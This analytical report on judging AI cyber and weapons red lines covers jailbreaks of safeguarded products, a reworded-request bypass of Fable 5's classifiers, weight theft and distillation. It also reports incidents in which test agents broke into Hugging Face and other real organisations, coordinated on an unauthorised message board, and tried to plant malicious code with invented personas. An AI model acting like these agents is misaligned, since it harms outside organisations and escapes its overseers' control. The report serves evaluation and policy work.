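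For a red line, the top score for capability gain is the most useful part of the framework because it calls for comparing the jailbroken product with the unmitigated model. A scorer needs that comparison to decide whether the results of tests without safeguards also describe the product. FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks does not include this comparison. A product with 448 universal jailbreaks could in principle give worse answers when jailbroken than the unmitigated model does.

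The bottom of the same scale is less useful here because it uses a different comparison. A score of 0 means the attacker could do as well with other tools, and those tools improve every year. A jailbreak rated 3 today could be rated 0 in 2028 even if the product behaves the same. Measuring marginal risk this way helps a security team decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it is poorly suited to a red line, which should set the same limit for every developer.

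Anthropic had published a similar draft in July 2026, after an incident that made Fable 5 temporarily unavailable. Its example of the moving baseline is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, because no other tool could find the flaw. Today a jailbreak that got the model to do the same thing would rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

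Anthropic gives its top score for capability gain to jailbreaks that produce work at the level of a domain expert or significantly speed up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score therefore measures how dangerous the output is, not how close the jailbroken product comes to the unmitigated model. A scorer can use both scales, because the Forum's top score shows that the safeguards no longer make a difference and Anthropic's shows how much harm could result.

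Anthropic's account of its classifiers also helps in judging what a jailbreak has unlocked. Anthropic intends Fable 5 to block clearly harmful work, such as ransomware, and high-risk work that professional testers do, such as writing exploits. As a precaution, it also blocks much low-risk work, such as some scanning of public systems. A jailbreak that unlocks only this low-risk work is a fault in the product, but it gives an attacker little that matters for the red line.

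The Forum is taking comments on its draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. A scorer can already use the draft's comparison with the unmitigated model, but should not present a rating under the draft as one based on an established standard.

### Misuse of safeguarded products

People have already misused products with their safeguards on. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

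This attack is the closest recorded case to the cyberattack red line, but it did not cross it. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, so the attack was not fully autonomous. Its purpose was to steal information, and Anthropic did not report serious financial losses. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, which is another reason to doubt that it could have run the campaign alone.

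The case is stronger evidence about the safeguards. A capable group got a commercial product to do most of the work of a real intrusion, and the product's refusals did not stop it. Anthropic's monitoring caught the campaign and the company closed the accounts, but the attackers had already entered some of their targets. Under OpenAI's three kinds of safeguard claim, this would count as a failure of robustness and a late success for monitoring.

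Timm and colleagues list other cases, including lone attackers who used AI models to plan shootings and bombings and a terrorist group that used them in combat and daily operations. Their sources include a news report on the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 and a Florida lawsuit, whose claims about ChatGPT are allegations. None of the cases they list involved a weapon of mass destruction. It is often unclear whether the person needed a jailbreak, because a question about explosives or a public place can look harmless by itself.

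These cases show that people who intend serious harm use ordinary commercial products. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because developers detect only some misuse and publish only some of what they detect. A developer with weak monitoring would have fewer cases to report.

### When a jailbreak justifies the unmitigated score

A scorer who applies a red line to the model without safeguards can ignore jailbreaks, because that model's score alone determines whether the line is crossed. If the scorer applies it to the whole deployed product instead, they have to decide whether a jailbreak makes the product as dangerous as the model without safeguards.

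The best way to find out is to run the capability tests again on the product with the jailbreak in use. Suppose the unmitigated model completes 80 of 100 dangerous tasks and the product completes 2 without the jailbreak. If the product completes 76 with the jailbreak, the safeguards make almost no difference to an attacker who has it, and the scorer should use the unmitigated score. If the product completes 20, the scorer should use 20 for attacks that rely on the jailbreak and keep the 80 for attacks that avoid the safeguards altogether, such as those using stolen weights. This avoids the problem that led OpenAI to drop its second score, because the tester no longer mistakes a refusal for an inability.

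Often nobody has run that comparison. Timm and colleagues cite earlier work that found jailbroken models gave worse answers, and newer research that found this drop in quality disappears as models become more capable. If a leading model has a working universal jailbreak, it is therefore better to assume that the jailbroken product performs about as well as the model without safeguards, until the developer shows otherwise. This also fits the Beijing signatories' decision to put the burden of proof on developers.

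The jailbreak has to be within reach of the people the red line is about. If a universal jailbreak costs a few hundred dollars to find, almost anyone with the right tools could find it. One that takes a specialist team several months may still matter for a state programme, which has the resources to find it, but it would not support the conclusion that the product helps novices. If the developer offers the dangerous abilities only to vetted customers, the scorer also needs to know whether the jailbreak works from an ordinary account.

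A jailbreak also has to work on enough of the task. A novice making a known pathogen needs many correct answers, so a trick that works on one question in 30 doesn't justify the unmitigated score. For the cyberattack red line, the jailbreak has to keep working throughout a long operation in which the model uses tools. FAR.AI scored only written answers and gave the models no tools, so even its results for Grok 4.5 don't show that a jailbroken Grok could carry out an attack by itself.

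A jailbreak that the developer has fixed is still good evidence about the period when it worked. If people could use it for three months, the product was as dangerous during those months as the jailbreak made it, and they still have anything they learned from it. The fix can improve the verdict for the present only if testers have attacked the repaired product. If a product has had new universal jailbreaks every few weeks, it is more realistic to assume that one works at any given time.

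On this basis, the July results justify using the unmitigated scores of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for written help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. They don't by themselves show that either model crossed the weapons line, because that depends on how much the unmitigated models can help, which FAR.AI did not measure. For biology, the random attacks don't justify using the unmitigated score of any of the four models.

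FAR.AI's results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol justify neither using the unmitigated score in any field nor assigning a score of zero. The accurate entry is "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random and 500 expert-built attacks, July 2026, adaptive attacks not tested". If a later tester breaks either product with an adaptive attack, the scorer can add that result without withdrawing the earlier one.

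## One model released in two versions: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had classifiers guarding dangerous subjects. Only vetted organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, which had its cyber classifiers switched off. Three days later the US government issued an order over a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic took both products offline. Both were back by 1 July. Anthropic had added a new classifier but announced no change to the model, so a verdict can depend heavily on safeguards alone.

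### The release of 9 June

Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). Cyber requests go through two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. If a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. API customers get a refusal unless they have asked for the same fallback.

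Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. But with safeguards off, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, wrote a full exploit in 88.4% of trials on known Firefox flaws, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

Mythos 5 went first to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme in early June. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry classifiers off and the cyber classifiers on. A scorer therefore can't tell from the name "Mythos 5" which safeguards are missing.

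By launch day, the UK AI Security Institute had made some progress in bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It took a few hours to find a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but it did not work reliably on long tasks. The institute was still testing, and warned that these times did not measure how strong the safeguards were.

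Other tests went better for Anthropic. A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. However, participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5, and they could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. A private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5% of a set of mostly simple cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8.

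### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found another way past the safeguards. Fable 5 refused to review some flawed code for security problems, but it wrote patches when the researchers reworded the request. It had to find the flaws to patch them, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses. This account comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, as reported in *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026).

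Amazon told Anthropic about the matter. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it with White House officials and then with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials.

Accounts of the next morning differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both products down, with no details of the threat.

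The formal directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both products off for everyone that evening.

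The directive covered Mythos 5 even though that version had no cyber classifiers to bypass, which suggests officials were worried about the underlying model as well as Fable's filter. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### The return of both products

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they first tried to show they had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the early changes inadequate, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

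On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main technical change, a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive work.

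Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

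### The government's case

The government has not published its technical evidence. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials and other sources who spoke to Axios. They said Amazon had reached parts of Mythos's abilities that threatened national security, and that Anthropic had dismissed the problem when it should have fixed it or paused access. One official said other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Another said the government had run its own tests, but did not share the results.

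The comparison with other models is the strongest part of this case. A gap in a filter matters more when the model behind it is more capable, and the Firefox results show how much more capable this model is than Opus 4.8. But the comparison justifies the order only if Amazon's technique unlocked those extra abilities.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It warned that if the government's standard were applied across the industry, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

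Moussouris supports the first claim. She read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. She is an outside expert, but Anthropic chose her and gave her the report. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter making a similar argument.

Anthropic's description of the finding became more serious. On 12 June, Anthropic said only that a few minor, known flaws had been discovered. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic still called this routine defensive work, but its published list of what Fable 5 should block puts exploit development in the high-risk group.

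The evidence that other models could do the same comes mainly from Anthropic. It says that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. The open letter supports the general point that several models can review code this way. But outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the specific comparison, because they cannot repeat it without Amazon's report.

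Even if the comparison is right, it doesn't show whether the same technique would get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find, because Amazon used code with known flaws that weaker models could also find. Testing this would require trying the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses. Nobody has published such a test, so Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities holds only for the examples in the report.

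Requests blocked by the new classifier now go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. If so, the classifier took very little away from attackers. In September, Anthropic relaxed the rule for the next version, Fable 5.1, to allow some vulnerability discovery.

Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source for this claim, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that CAISI had rejected the first fixes. Both could be true if CAISI considered the safeguards strong by industry standards but not strong enough for this model.

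Anthropic's warning about halting all deployments would be right if any narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall, since the UK institute has broken every system it has tested. Some press accounts said officials demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass. But an official told Axios that the concern applied only to models at Mythos's level or above, and the government let Fable 5 return after Anthropic had blocked one technique, without proof that no others existed. The standard the government applied in the end was therefore milder than the one Anthropic described. It still affected OpenAI, which limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

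The dispute also drew attention away from the UK institute's finding, which a scorer should give more weight than Amazon's. The institute got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task, while Amazon got patches and one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had disclosed a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result, but its system card had included the institute's finding since launch day.

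### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious the jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, a forerunner of the framework that the Frontier Model Forum released in November. The draft scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

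A rater scores the jailbreak on four criteria that closely match the Forum's, which are capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. The sum of the scores sets a provisional level, which raters may raise, for instance if no quick fix exists, but may not lower. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

That rule decides the result for Amazon's finding.

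| Score | If other models can do the same | If it also finds flaws only Mythos can find |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | High |
| Breadth | Not scored | Above 0, because it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Fairly high, because the request was simple, though the researchers did some work by hand |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Very high once the press had described it |
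| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

On the published evidence, the finding scores CJS-0. But that score depends on Anthropic's tests of other models, and a single good result on harder flaws could raise it almost to the top of the scale. So a scorer should write "CJS-0 on the examples reported, harder flaws not tested". Anthropic also wrote the scale after the dispute and had an interest in how the finding would score.

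### The verdict on three dates

The verdict on the underlying model was the same on 9 June, 12 June and 1 July, because neither the jailbreak nor the new classifier changed what the model could do.

The best evidence on the cyberattack red line comes from the UK institute's simulated networks. Mythos 5 completed a whole attack on a small company network in 6 of 10 attempts, starting inside the network and with nobody defending it. On a similar network with basic defences, it got as far as step 21 of 23 but never finished. The institute judged Mythos 5 capable of attacking small, poorly secured company networks once it had access.

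This goes further than the exploit tests because the model completed an attack by itself. Whether it crosses the line depends on what counts as a serious loss. One small company's losses would fall far short of $1 billion, the reference point suggested earlier, so "crossing possible but not shown" is the fairest entry. A scorer using a much lower figure could reasonably record a crossing.

The weapons red line gets the same entry, though the case that the model crossed it is stronger. Anthropic placed the model below its own threshold for novel weapons, but said that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is close to the red line's wording, but it is a judgement based largely on expert exercises.

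For the products, the verdict on cyberattacks changed with access.

| Date | Underlying model | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Crossing possible but not shown | No crossing shown; the UK institute had a partial jailbreak | Depends on the vetting |
| 12 June, after the shutdown | Same | Not available to users | Not available to users |
| 1 July | Same | No crossing shown; one known technique mostly blocked | Depends on the vetting |

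Amazon's finding would not have changed the entry for Fable 5 on the afternoon of 12 June, because finding flaws, patching them and demonstrating one exploit falls far short of carrying out a damaging attack alone. A red line sets the same limit for every developer, so a scorer should rely on this reason and not on Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same.

Anthropic had not proved that the UK institute's jailbreak would fail in a longer attack, so a scorer who puts the burden of proof on developers would add "not shown to be safe" for both 9 June and 1 July. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in its July tests, but it did not try adaptive attacks, so that doubt remains.

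The dispute did not affect the weapons verdict for Fable 5, because Amazon's technique concerned software and Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 throughout.

### Vetted access as a safeguard

The government let the version with fewer safeguards return first, trusting a short list of users more than it trusted classifiers on the same underlying model. For four days, more than 100 organisations were eligible to use Mythos 5 with its cyber classifiers off, while Fable 5, with all its classifiers on, remained unavailable.

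That choice makes sense because a public filter has to withstand anyone who opens an account, whereas a vetted programme keeps most attackers from trying. But approved users get nearly all of the model's cyber ability, so anyone who steals one of their accounts needs no jailbreak. Monitoring then has to catch the misuse, which is partly why Anthropic keeps records of all Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days.

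Anthropic published far less evidence about its vetting than about its classifiers. It reported how many people attacked the classifiers and how often those attacks succeeded, but it did not report a comparable test of whether an impostor could join Glasswing or use a member's account.

The list caused a dispute before Fable 5 came out. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Developers and governments can disagree about who is trustworthy, so a scorer needs to know who approves the list, how many people at each organisation can use the model,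 and how quickly the developer can cut off access.

The developer also has to be able to enforce an access rule. The June directive was an access rule that would have let Americans keep using both products. Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so it could comply only by shutting everyone out.

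## Stolen weights and use inside the developer

Vetting, classifiers and account bans affect only people who reach a model through its developer's servers. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of them. The developer's staff can also switch many of them off, and often do to test what a model can do. In both cases the model runs without its product safeguards, without anyone having to jailbreak it.

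### What a thief gets

The only safeguards left in a stolen copy are the model's trained refusals, which the thief can train away. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could catch people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development partly because it oversees the system the model runs on. Anthropic would have no records of how people used a stolen copy and couldn't stop them by closing their accounts.

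A thief who has the weights still needs enough computing power to run the model and the software that lets it use tools. That software can affect how well the model carries out a cyberattack. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, the know-how behind a model is also hard to steal in one go, because it lies in source code, documents, experiments and people's expertise. A thief may therefore be unable to build the next model. This protects the developer's lead but matters little for scoring a red line, because the stolen model already has the abilities that the tests found.

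The danger also depends on which copy the thief takes. Developers save versions of a model at different stages, and a helpful-only copy is the worst one to lose. After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI moved the saved versions of one family of research models into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original research locations. A scorer should ask how the developer guards every copy, including those that never became products.

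### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, identifies 38 ways to steal a developer's model weights. It also defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy opportunities |
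| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Even SL5, the highest security level, does not guarantee protection against such operations. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first issued in May 2026, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" them.

The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said that developers' actual security levels were not public. She estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might be starting on parts of SL4. There appears to be no public audit that confirms her estimate or places any leading developer at a particular level. IFP, a policy institute, has published a proposal by a contributor to the RAND report for a national effort to reach SL5, which suggests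 that he did not think developers had reached that level.

RAND has also studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards. It lists capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement as the four foundations of a working system. A scorer should treat a developer's unverified statement about its own security like an untested claim about a filter.

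In July 2026, some of OpenAI's test agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster and obtained access tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's secrets, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had started inside a research environment that was supposed to isolate them. This accidental test doesn't settle OpenAI's security level, because a developer may guard its most valuable weights separately from its test machines. But SL3 includes protection against insiders, and the agents were in much the same position as an insider with limited permissions.

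The levels also become less reassuring as models improve. IFP warns that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources, so a criminal group with a capable model might mount an attack that once required a state. A developer that could stop criminals in 2024 may not be able to stop them in 2027, so a security level, like a jailbreak result, should be reported with a date.

### What an absence of thefts can show

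There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights from its developer. This is reassuring only if someone would discover a theft and disclose it.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. On 27 June, an OpenAI security tool raised an alert about the test agents. Staff traced the activity to a cyber test but decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service, and two days later they resumed the tests. The attack followed within a week.

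Anthropic found its own three incidents in late July, and only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. A state agency that stole weights would probably hide more carefully, and would have little reason to announce its success.

The effect of silence can be worked out. Let *p* be the chance that a theft has happened, judged before considering the lack of reports, and let *d* be the chance that a theft would have become public by now. The chance that a theft has happened, given that nobody has reported one, is:

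*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

A lack of reports is stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states, because criminals would probably try to sell the model or demand a ransom, which makes discovery more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a scorer starts with a 20% chance that a state has stolen a certain model and thinks the public would learn of only one such theft in four. The lack of reports lowers the estimate only to about 16%. If the scorer starts with the same 20% for criminals but puts the chance of discovery at 80%, the estimate falls to about 5%.

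### Distillation as partial copying

A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, and so copy part of that model's ability without taking its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers commonly and legitimately use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach, so checking each account's volume might not reveal the campaign. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had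 developed ways round OpenAI's access restrictions to collect answers.

The US government then made the same accusation. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk reports that the agencies described millions of interactions with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

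The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusations made in the spring and said Beijing valued protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reported. Fortune (2026) also noted a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Outsiders have little independent evidence about the scale because the American developers hold the account records and compete with the companies they accuse.

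A scorer can set aside the legal question and ask how much dangerous ability the copy gains. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) measured this for hazardous chemistry in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They trained open-weight models on answers from leading models whose safeguards were on, and closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted leading model. If the open model scored 20 on a test and the unrestricted model scored 80, closing 40% of the gap would raise the open model's score to 44. The gain was larger when they used a more capable leading model or more of its answers.

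A distilled copy is therefore a new model that needs its own tests. The original's unmitigated score would probably overstate the copy's ability, but the copy isn't harmless just because the original's filters worked. Some developers try to block distillation directly, as Anthropic does with Fable 5's distillation classifier. Kratsios also warned that distillation can strip away guardrails, though he was referring to those meant to keep answers politically neutral and truthful, not those against weapons.

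### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. The company did not know which model was responsible and suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both suggestions were wrong, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had broken in while taking a cybersecurity test.

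Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither had the cyber safeguards, standing instructions or automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI initially said the models had "reduced cyber refusals", according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Models with reduced refusals may still refuse some requests, so the incident may understate what a helpful-only version could do.

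The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, according to a later account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. It had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, but there appears to be no public estimate of the cost.

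The attack was autonomous in the sense that the cyberattack red line uses. OpenAI had told the agents to solve a test, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face or guided them through it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. One agent working alone might have achieved much less. The red line covers "systems", a word broad enough to include a group of agents working together.

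The documented harm was far below the $1 billion reference point for serious financial losses, but the line covers what a system is able to do. The agents were looking for answers to a test, and they got far enough into a real company's network that they could probably have done much more damage if they had tried. This is stronger evidence than Astra's browser exploit because the agents completed a whole attack on a defended target. A scorer who tests the weights could reasonably record the research model as "probably crossed", with a note that the size of the possible loss is an inference.

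The evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol supports a weaker entry, "crossing possible but not shown." One of its agents reproduced an attack that another agent had already used, and Hugging Face's systems denied its attempts to get wider access.

The result does not transfer to OpenAI's products. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate. But those tests measured what models do when nobody has asked them to attack such systems, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a customer deliberately tries to use the product for an attack.

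Outsiders have checked part of OpenAI's account. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific. They focused on how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July, so their work is better evidence about autonomy than about the cost of the damage.

### Anthropic's three organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, the models had internet access even though their instructions said they did not. Anthropic had left off the classifiers and monitoring used in its products, but the models still had their safety training and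 were not helpful-only versions.

Each incident involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of one company's production data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to reach more of that company's infrastructure. It had considered whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was still in a simulation.
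- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Most runs never led to a real target, so this rate doesn't measure how often a model would attack successfully if someone pointed it at one.

The models chose and attacked these targets without human direction, so the word "autonomously" fits. They were following test instructions to attack something, so the incidents are evidence of ability more than of a desire to cause harm. Anthropic reported no financial losses and said the models used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The incidents are therefore consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's finding, from a simulation, that Mythos 5 could attack small, poorly secured networks, and they make that finding more convincing because the targets were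 real companies. They do not show that any of the models could cause serious losses, so Mythos 5 keeps its entry of "crossing possible but not shown".

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a similar problem in its own tests in its *Incident Report*. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. AISI chose both settings to measure the models' full ability. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the runs within an hour.

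AISI identified 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test's scope, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five, included at least one. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

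AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it said human vigilance had narrowly prevented the agents from succeeding in several cases. The agents acted autonomously, but a failed attempt does not show that a system can cause serious losses. It also does not show that the system cannot, because the agents were trying to solve a challenge, not to cause losses, and another maintainer might have accepted the code.

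| Incident | Safeguards that were off | Documented harm | Does it meet the cyberattack line's words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Product classifiers, instructions and automatic review; refusals reduced | Break-in, stolen credentials and code, five customer datasets accessed | Autonomous; serious loss not documented but probably within the research model's ability |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Classifiers and monitoring; safety training stayed on | Stolen credentials, several hundred rows of data accessed, malicious code run on 15 systems | Autonomous; ability to cause serious loss not shown |
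| AISI's 122 runs | Developers' cyber classifiers | No real-world harm found | Autonomous attempts; ability to cause serious loss not shown |

Most public information about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them. Anthropic and AISI both said they planned independent reviews with METR. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious.

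None of the three incidents involved an employee who wanted to cause harm, so they are poor evidence about insider misuse, including help with weapons. To assess that risk, a scorer needs to know how many people can run the model without safeguards and whether anyone reviews their requests. OpenAI said only a small number of its staff used the research model. That limits deliberate misuse, but it did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents acted without a malicious user directing them.

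### An estimate for each attacker

Attackers differ greatly in their chances of getting a model without safeguards, so one estimate cannot cover all of them.

| Who might cause harm | Chance of stealing the weights | Chance of using the model inside the developer | Score to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Close to zero | Close to zero | Safeguarded product, including jailbreaks that a novice could find or buy |
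| Criminal group | Low if the developer meets SL3, higher otherwise | Low, mainly through a bribed or threatened employee | Mostly the product, with theft as a less likely case |
| Employee or contractor | Depends on access to the weights | High for staff with permission to run the model | Unmitigated model for those staff |
| Capable state | Substantial unless the developer can show strong evidence of SL5 | Possible through a recruited employee | Unmitigated model, with the estimated chance of theft |
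| Agents acting without an attacker | Theft not needed | Depends on isolation and monitoring | The version under test, with its actual safeguards |

The period matters as well as the attacker. Suppose a scorer gives a state a 20% chance of stealing a model's weights in any year, and treats the years as independent. Over three years, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)³ ≈ 0.49

The risk of theft continues after the product is withdrawn, because a thief can still take any copy that the developer keeps. The 20% figure is a judgement, since there is no record of confirmed thefts to base it on. A range of 5% to 40% a year would give a chance of theft of about 14% to 78% over three years, and a scorer should publish that range instead of a single figure.

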